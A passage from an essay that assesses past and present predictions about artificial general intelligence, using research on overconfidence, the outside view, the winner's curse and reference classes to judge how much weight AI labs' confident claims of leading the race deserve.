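| Singularity Institute, 2001: its AI will surpass people | Know-how, timing | A design document | 2020 | Missed |
| DeepMind's founders, 2010: general intelligence will come from learning systems | Know-how | Little | None | Very successful so far; not settled |
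| Sutskever, 2017: robotics solved | Timing | Progress on a video game | July 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, 2018: OpenAI has no chance against Google without a dramatic change | Rank | Google's money and research papers | None | Never cleanly tested; OpenAI took the lead |
| OpenAI, 2020: larger models will be better | Know-how | A measured curve | None | Right so far |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | Timing | AI wrote roughly a quarter of the code at some large companies | September 2025 | Missed for the industry |
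| Altman, October 2025: an automated research intern | Timing | Agents that already did some of the work | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account |
| Brockman, September 2026: AGI is probably here | Know-how | Record scores in mathematics and unfamiliar games | None | Depends on the definition; premature by OpenAI's own |

These claims are famous, so counting how many were right would not give a success rate. But the claims that held up best mostly rested on evidence closely related to what they claimed. OpenAI had measured what happened when it made models larger, whereas Simon and Newell extrapolated from a program that proved theorems in elementary logic to a computer world chess champion. DeepMind's founders are the exception, since they had little evidence and chose well.

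Hedging was a poor guide to whether a forecast would hold. Altman warned that OpenAI might "totally fail" to build its research intern, then announced it on time. The Singularity Institute called its date "only a guess" and gave a fifteen-year range, but still missed it.

### Solving the easy problems first

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel eventually named Dreyfus's objection to early AI the first-step fallacy. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI research has been inching along a continuum toward full AI from the start, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress".

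Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation and had seen how the mistake happens. In a passage that Dreyfus quoted in 1965, he recalled that researchers solved many problems in the first year, and many came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed". Suppose a translation project has to solve 100 problems and solves 90 in a year. At that pace, it will solve the other ten in about six more weeks. But if each of them takes two years, the project has twenty years to go. Goertzel's team, which thought it was nearly finished in 1999 and again at the end of 2000, may have made this kind of mistake.

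Optimists replied that nobody had found a barrier. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened a 1963 anthology by asking whether there was any reason to think machines would never match human intelligence, and answered, "None whatever." Dreyfus rewrote the passage for a fifteenth-century alchemist, who has transformed a few base metals and sees no reason he should not find the philosopher's stone. Dreyfus had a fair point, since failing to prove something impossible doesn't show that your method is getting closer to it. He added that people did eventually make gold from lead, but by working on atomic nuclei. Machine translation and dictation were also achieved by different methods from those first promised.

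Observers can easily see the first-step fallacy where there isn't one. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* gives Deep Blue and GPT-3 as examples of systems that people called steps toward general AI. Deep Blue is a good example of the fallacy, because searching chess positions faster does not help a computer hold a conversation. GPT-3 now seems to be a bad example, since its successors use the same basic method and can do far more of what people do. An outsider in 2020 could not have inferred this from GPT-3's best answers, which might have been as isolated an achievement as Deep Blue's chess. The scaling curve was better evidence because it connected each model to the next.

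### Planning from the inside

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, in which people predict from their own plan and how they imagine it unfolding. The alternative, the outside view, starts from how similar projects turned out.

Their main example, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints, is a team in Israel that included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and was writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making in 1976. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed for a complete draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long comparable teams had taken from that stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly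 below average. The team finished about eight years later.

The expert already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate. Nobody at the meeting disputed his figures, but nobody wanted to abandon the project, so the team stopped discussing the figures and carried on. Kahneman has since written, in an extract in McKinsey Quarterly, that the accuracy of the outside forecast was "surely a fluke" and that one story can't prove the method works. He argues for the method on more general grounds: a suitable set of past cases shows roughly what to expect, and may show that a team's own forecast is far off.

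AI groups have ignored outside views that were just as easy to get. Most of MITI's earlier joint software projects had failed before it planned the Fifth Generation, and Lenat had watched two of his own programs stall before he started Cyc. He explained that those programs lacked common sense, which Cyc would have. Most teams can explain why earlier failures don't apply to them, and sometimes they are right, as Sutskever was in 2017 when he said that neural networks had only needed modern hardware. Such an explanation is therefore a reason to test the idea before the deadline.

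### Who becomes a founder, and who gets paid

Founders can be overconfident even if researchers in general are not. Suppose a hundred researchers estimate their chances of building a thinking machine, and their estimates are right on average. If the ten with the highest estimates start companies, most of those ten will have estimated too high, even though nobody was biased.

Investors then select for confidence again, because a founder who promises to be first can usually raise money more easily than one who promises a one-in-five chance. Some founders may exaggerate on purpose. *Delusions of Success*, a comment on a later article by Lovallo and Kahneman, says the two underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. That probably happens in AI too, but several people in these cases clearly believed what they said. A few dozen of Webmind's engineers kept working on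 their engine without pay after the investors had gone, and Lenat spent 39 years on Cyc.

By 2019 some critics were calling predictions that AGI would come soon a scam, kept going by the money and attention they attracted. But other groups have incentives too. Universities and think tanks sell advice, so they gain when a technology seems dangerous enough to need it. Researchers who remembered earlier funding cuts had a reason to sound cautious, since they could lose their grants if the field broke its promises again. Many of the people predicting AGI soon worked for nonprofits and had no product to sell. One sceptic from that debate conceded six years later that AI had been badly underrated in 2019, whatever the motives of its promoters.

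As with Brockman's and Huang's statements about AGI, a speaker's incentive to make a claim is a reason to give the claim little weight, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely. We should go back to what we believed before the person spoke.

### Rivals are skilled too

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, studied how people decide whether to compete. In each round of a game, players chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If nine people entered a market with room for four, the five losers lost $50 in total, so the entrants as a group made nothing. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on skill at a quiz or puzzles.

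More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. The difference was greatest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would help them win. Camerer and Lovallo attributed this to what they called reference group neglect, as Collins explains in *Overconfidence*. People who volunteered because they were good at quizzes seemed to forget that the other volunteers had done the same. Many entered even though they expected the entrants as a group to lose money.

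An AI lab can easily make this mistake. Its staff can see that they are much better than most programmers, but so are their competitors' staff. In 2018, when Brockman called OpenAI's team the "most talent dense" in the field, Google had been hiring from the same small pool for years.

A later experiment complicates this. Collins reports that Moore and colleagues found in 2007 that people gave too little weight to their competitors, but that too many entered an industry when it looked easy and too few when it looked hard. That fits Moore and Healy's finding that people rank themselves too low on hard tasks. Building AGI looks extremely hard, but perhaps it looks easy to the groups that claim to be ahead. Goertzel thought he had the whole design, and Yudkowsky thought a few brilliant people with a deep theory might be enough. If so, their overplacement came from overestimation, meaning they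 thought they would beat everyone because they thought they had solved the problem.

The best evidence in this literature on real businesses is older. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most by starting a company and about 30% by buying one. Half had owned the business for a year or less. Each owner rated the odds of success for their own business, and for "any business like yours", from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10.

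| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds out of 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Rated 7 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Rated 10 | 33% | 11% |

Sixty-eight percent of the owners rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, and only 5% rated them below. About a third of those who were certain they would succeed gave a similar business no better than an even chance. Between half and 71% of businesses in the earlier studies that Cooper and colleagues reviewed had closed or changed hands within about five years. This range isn't quite a failure rate, because some owners sell at a profit, and the survey did not define success.

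Cooper and colleagues also checked whether owners had good reasons for their confidence, using nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, partners, experience and starting capital. Together, the factors explained about 1% of the variation in how owners rated their own odds. Owners with more education and capital were slightly more confident, but on the whole the poorly prepared were as optimistic as the well prepared. The survey did not track which businesses survived, so confidence might have reflected something the nine factors missed. Still, the result suggests that a founder's confidence is very weak evidence of the company's strength.

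### The winner's curse

When oil companies bid for drilling rights, each estimates how much oil the land holds. The highest bidder has usually overestimated, so it tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse, and something similar happens when AI teams estimate their own position.

Suppose five teams are exactly level. Each estimates its lead over the others, and the estimates are typically wrong by about six months in either direction (a standard deviation of six months). On average, the most optimistic team will think it is seven months ahead. Its staff may be honest and no worse at estimating than anyone else, but their estimate has the largest error in their own favour. If only that team speaks up, the public will hear a confident claim to a lead that no team has.

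The same arithmetic shows how far such a team should correct itself. Suppose the teams do differ, with true positions typically three months from the average, and their errors are still typically six months. A team that estimates it is seven months ahead should then believe:

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 6^2} \times 7 = 1.4 \text{ months}$$

Four-fifths of the team's apparent seven-month lead is probably error. With better measurement, the share due to error would be smaller. If errors were typically one month, the team should estimate its lead at 6.3 months.

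Real labs can compare their released models on public tests, which should reduce these errors. But they can't see each other's unreleased models. Public rankings can also change quickly. In September 2026, a five-point lead on Artificial Analysis's index disappeared within a week when Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests. The gaps between the leading labs still seem small compared with the uncertainty about their size.

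### Why the confident might be right

Every technology has a period before it first works, so past failures alone don't show that the next attempt will fail. Inventors had been making electric lamps for decades when Thomas Edison told reporters in 1878 that he had solved the problem of electric light. He needed more than another year to make a bulb that lasted. Someone who dismissed his claim because of the earlier failures would have been right only until then. Earlier failures can also help the next inventor by showing what to avoid.

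In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews makes this case as a former sceptic. In 2015 he covered a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, and wrote that their growing interest in AI distracted from the world's poor. Several people he met there went on to do important work in AI. Chris Olah, for instance, helped found the study of what happens inside neural networks and co-founded Anthropic. Matthews had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed.

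Matthews also points to numerical forecasts. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted extremely fast progress, including $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. When Matthews wrote, the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. Matthews works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, so he is not a neutral judge. He mentions that an earlier circle of futurists, the Extropians, had a much worse record. But he is right that dismissing people because their predictions sounded strange was a bad rule in 2015.

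Today's labs also have products with more than a billion users and ways to measure progress, which Simon, Lenat and Goertzel lacked. For example, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, has risen quickly for years. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* collects objections to this work, including one from Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, who thinks it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from METR's benchmark. That claim is too strong, because although the exact task lengths may not mean much, since tidy test problems differ from ordinary work, OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks rose over the same period.

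These are good reasons to take claims about know-how more seriously than in 1957, but weaker reasons to believe the dates a lab predicts. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks through decades when few others did, and he was right about them. Yet in 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still employ them. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* describes this as a prediction that AI would replace radiologists by 2021, which is slightly less cautious than what he said.

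The trends provide almost no evidence about who will be first, because all the leading labs use similar methods, buy similar chips and have improved at similar rates. The people Matthews admires bet that AI would be important, which could be true whichever company is first.

### Which past cases are similar enough?

The outside view requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and the choice of class largely determines the answer. People choose very different ones. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares today's forecasters with religious movements that expected the end of the world, and with the forecasters' own earlier predictions, some of which gave dates that have passed. Matthews compares today's forecasters with people who took AI seriously in 2015.

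Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, complain that people who take the outside view rarely justify their grouping beyond saying that the cases look alike. They propose testing a grouping by imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. For instance, Robin Hanson predicted the date of an AI revolution from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. But if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, so those dates are a shaky basis for a forecast. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does better because it is hard to think of a small change to history that would have stopped it.

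The test is useful for claims about rank. OpenAI's success after 2022 may have depended on Google's managers being unwilling to release their own chatbot in 2021. If they had released it, we might now conclude that money and research papers decide who wins, as Musk expected, rather than that a bold small company can beat a giant. Large language models would probably have succeeded either way.

The comparison with religious movements fails because it rests on how people talk and leaves out the test scores that improve from year to year in AI, which a prophecy doesn't have. Past claims that AGI was near are a better comparison, but all of them must have failed, because the first success would have ended the series. That record doesn't imply that the next group has no chance. If ten similar groups have failed, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the next one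 a chance of 1 in 12, or about 8%. It is doubtful, though, that the groups are similar, since a lab with large language models has much less in common with Cyc than Cyc had with the expert systems before it.

For dates, I would look at self-driving cars.

*What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) compares the mood of the AI industry in early 2025 with that of the self-driving industry in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Google's sister company Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Waymo bought far fewer, and several of its rivals later closed, but it went on to run driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo was right that it knew how to build driverless cars and that it was ahead of other American companies, but it was badly wrong about how long the work would take. The AI labs' record on dated promises looks similar. They have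 sometimes met narrow goals on time, but they have usually been late with broad ones.

Credentials do not settle which forecasters to trust either. Dreyfus's criticism proved more reliable than the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, although he was an outsider and the field's leading experts wrote the proposal. Armstrong and colleagues note that by any reasonable measure the proposal should have been more reliable. They also had volunteers check the predictions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate, which is a reason to be careful when a company announces that it has met its own goal.

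### How far a confident claim should move an estimate

Suppose five labs seem equally likely to build AGI first and one of them will, so each has a 20% chance. One lab then says it is confident of winning. How much that matters depends on how often losers say the same thing. Say that 95% of eventual winners are confident at this stage, and 70% of eventual losers. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but Cooper and colleagues' survey suggests that confidence is common among the badly prepared too. The lab's chance becomes:

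$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.19}{0.75} \approx 25\%$$

So although nearly every winner is confident, learning that a lab is confident raises the estimate of its chance of winning by only about five percentage points. A lack of confidence would be more informative, because with the same inputs, the estimate for a lab that privately admitted it did not expect to win would fall from 20% to 4%.

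It also matters what the other labs believe. If their confidence is otherwise independent, the chances work out like this:

| Confident labs, out of five | Chance for each confident lab | Chance for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 8% |
| 2 | 42% | 5% |
| 3 | 31% | 4% |
| 4 | 24% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | – |

When all five are confident, each one's chance returns to 20%, because the chances must sum to one. Leaders at Google, OpenAI and xAI have all made confident claims, so the real situation is probably closer to the bottom of this table than the top.

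To raise a lab's chance of winning from 20% to 50%, evidence would have to be four times as likely to come from the eventual winner as from a loser. For example, outside evaluators might test every lab's unreleased models on secret questions and find one lab six months ahead. If half of eventual winners would have such a lead at this stage and only a tenth of losers would, that lab's chance would rise from 20% to 56%. A record of difficult forecasts that the lab published and then met would also help, if someone else scored them and its rivals had not done equally well. So would a concession from a competitor, like Musk's in July 2026 that Anthropic was ahead, because he had strong reasons not to make it.
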